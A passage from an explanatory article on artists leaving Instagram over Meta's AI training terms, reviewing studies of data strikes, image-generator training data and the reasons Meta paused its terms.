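The study can't establish why the digital artists posted less. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had all become widely available in the preceding months, so competition from them, rather than the use of artists' work in training, may have discouraged some artists. Craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, perhaps to stay visible among the AI pictures, which would exaggerate the gap. But Lin collected the data about ten months after the launch and could not include people who had already closed their accounts. The study is therefore much better evidence about artists who stayed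 and posted less than about those who left.

Two other studies that Lin summarises found larger reactions. Artists on the Chinese site LOFTER posted 40% to 50% less after it introduced a generator, and their posting did not recover when the site removed it. When a stock-picture site released 25,000 images for AI research, the photographers whose pictures it included cut their uploads by 40%. The LOFTER result suggests Meta may not win artists back by pausing its terms.

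### Data strikes

The case for leaving is strongest when people leave together. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes one woman who spent six miserable weeks without the large technology companies' services, and the companies didn't notice. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes an alternative, the data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data so that a company has less to train on.

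In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender, a program that predicts which films each user will like. They took a million ratings from 6,040 users, removed those of a random group, trained the recommender on the rest and measured how well it worked for everybody. The groups ranged from 0.01% to 99% of users, and the researchers repeated the simulation 250 times at each size with different people.

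The measure, surfaced hits, is the share of films a user rated at least four stars that the recommender places high enough on that user's list. If a user liked six of ten test films, and five of those are in the recommender's top six, it has surfaced five of six hits. With all the data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits. Ranking films by their average rating, with no personalisation, was only 1.4 percentage points worse. When 30% of users went on strike, the share of hits surfaced fell by 0.7 points, so users lost about half the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced performance to that of a method from 1999.

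The researchers then tried a dataset 20 times as large.

| Effect of a 30% strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to image generators. A recommender works badly for strikers because it lacks data on what they like, but an image generator can work for its users without any particular artist's pictures. An artists' strike therefore has to make the model worse for everyone else, and the recommender strikes hardly did that in the larger dataset. Vincent and colleagues found that 77% of users in that dataset would have had to strike to make recommendations as much worse for non-strikers as a 30% strike did in the smaller one.

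They considered 30% realistic because surveys had found that between 28% and 35% of consumers had boycotted or favoured a company for political reasons. That benchmark is generous, since it is much easier to have boycotted something once than to join a particular strike. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix's subscribers at about 55 million people. Instagram reached three billion users in 2025, so 30% of them would be 900 million.

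Smaller groups could do more damage in their own area than elsewhere. When half the horror fans went on strike, the recommender's performance fell about seven times as much for the other horror fans as for everybody else. Similarly, if most of the people who paint a rare subject withdrew, a generator might get worse at that subject but not noticeably worse at common ones such as foxes.

### Whether a strike would weaken an image generator

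The simulated company retrained its recommender without the strikers' data, but image developers can keep using pictures they have already collected, so a strike mostly reduces what they add. Suppose a developer has a billion pictures and would collect another 100 million next year. If people withhold 30% of the new ones, the developer ends up with 1.07 billion instead of 1.1 billion, a difference of less than 3%. The effect would be greater on new styles and subjects, which older collections don't contain.

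Gokaslan and colleagues built the CommonCanvas generators from a collection of 70 million openly licensed pictures, about 3% of the number of English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B. People rated the generators about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. If that result held generally, a developer could lose 97% of its pictures and still build a comparable model, but it may not hold for the much better generators of late 2026. The captions also came from another model that had learned from web images, so the experiment did not entirely remove the web's contribution.

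Ren and colleagues trained a generator almost entirely on photographs, which comes closer to simulating a strike by artists alone. The generator was poor at copying a style from a reference image but imitated artists well after fine-tuning on a few paintings by each. A strike by nearly every artist could therefore weaken a generator's ability to produce art, but a developer could recover much of that ability by paying a small number of artists.

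Developers can also buy pictures from stock agencies. Shutterstock runs a data-licensing business, and *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) cites the company's help page about it, updated in September 2026. A strike would have to include the people who supply those agencies, and some of them welcome the income.

Synthetic images, generated by other models, are a less reliable substitute. *Dream machine* (2026) describes model collapse, in which models that train on earlier models' output gradually lose rare and distinctive material. In the experiments it summarises, the results had become noticeably more uniform by the fifth or sixth round. This is good evidence that developers need human work, but weaker evidence that they need new human work, because they can mix synthetic images with the human pictures they already hold, which should reduce the problem.

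*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, acknowledges that creators' resistance to scraping leaves developers with less diverse, high-quality material for training. But the experiments suggest that a general image generator would get much worse only if nearly all artists took part, and participation that high is very unlikely.

Artists who withhold their pictures from one company might gain more by also giving them to a competitor, which Vincent and Hecht call "conscious data contribution". If the artists who left Instagram licensed their work to a developer that asks permission first, they would help show that such a company can compete.

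### How much the departures explain Meta's pause

A strike can also work politically, by making a policy embarrassing or expensive before the strike affects any model. Leaving a platform has an advantage here over only withholding data. In Vincent and colleagues' simulation, a 30% boycott, in which people also stopped using the service, reduced surfaced hits from 77.4% to 53.9%, mainly because the users who left no longer received recommendations. An artist who leaves Instagram likewise gives followers one less reason to visit and see advertisements.

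Accounts disagree about who prompted Meta to pause its commercial terms. InternetUA says Meta acted under pressure from the creative community. Cole mentions journalists and users, while the Associated Press credits media companies and open-web advocates.

The dates fit the Associated Press's account best. Meta removed the word "train" on 16 October, six days before Wimberley called for the blackout. It postponed the terms on 23 October, before the blackout began. The blackout was under way when Meta paused the terms indefinitely on 5 November, but by then a Norwegian court had blocked them and the British competition regulator had opened an investigation. Tameez quotes Meta's spokesman, who said "We've heard publishers' feedback" and did not mention artists. Some departures, including Waldron's deletion of her pages in November, came too late to influence the first decisions.

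Publishers also had the advantage of being able to say what would satisfy them. Norway's media association demanded that Meta respect reservations against scraping, pay for journalism under separate agreements, and not disadvantage publishers who refused the terms. Artists who left one at a time had nobody to negotiate for them or offer their return in exchange for concessions. In July, the American actors' union objected to Muse Image's use of public profiles, and Meta withdrew the feature within days.

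The departures probably explain only a small part of the pause. They may have mattered more than the public record shows, because Meta hasn't said how many business accounts closed. One departure can also lead to others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in 1978 with a model of how crowds form. Suppose one of 100 illustrators will leave whatever happens, another will leave once one person has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. All 100 end up leaving. If the second illustrator waits for two departures instead of one, only the first leaves. A public blackout with a fixed date helps with this because everyone can see that others are taking part.

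### Leaving on principle

For many artists, leaving a platform can be worthwhile even if it doesn't weaken a model or change a company's policy. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, which draws on interviews with 15 queer artists, describes their refusal to use generative AI as collective resistance that takes continuing work. It also treats refusal as a way to build something different, as fan communities did when they set up their own sites after commercial platforms pushed out some of their work. An artist who leaves Instagram for a small, artist-run site may value the community there even if leaving has no effect on Meta's next model.

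People can reasonably refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even when they can't stop it. The usual objection to leaving is that Meta will train its models anyway. That is true, but the same reasoning would excuse an illustrator who drew cigarette advertisements because somebody else would have taken the job. The argument for refusing is stronger for new pictures, which an artist can decline to supply, than for old ones, because Meta may go on using its copies after the artist has left.

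Artists who stay haven't necessarily agreed to training. Someone who depends on Instagram for half their income has little choice, and McKay described leaving as a hard decision between protecting the work and keeping a livelihood. It would be unfair to treat the artists who can afford to leave as the only ones with principles.

For some artists, leaving is also a relief. Waldron called the planned terms the last straw and said she was glad she no longer had to worry about running the accounts.
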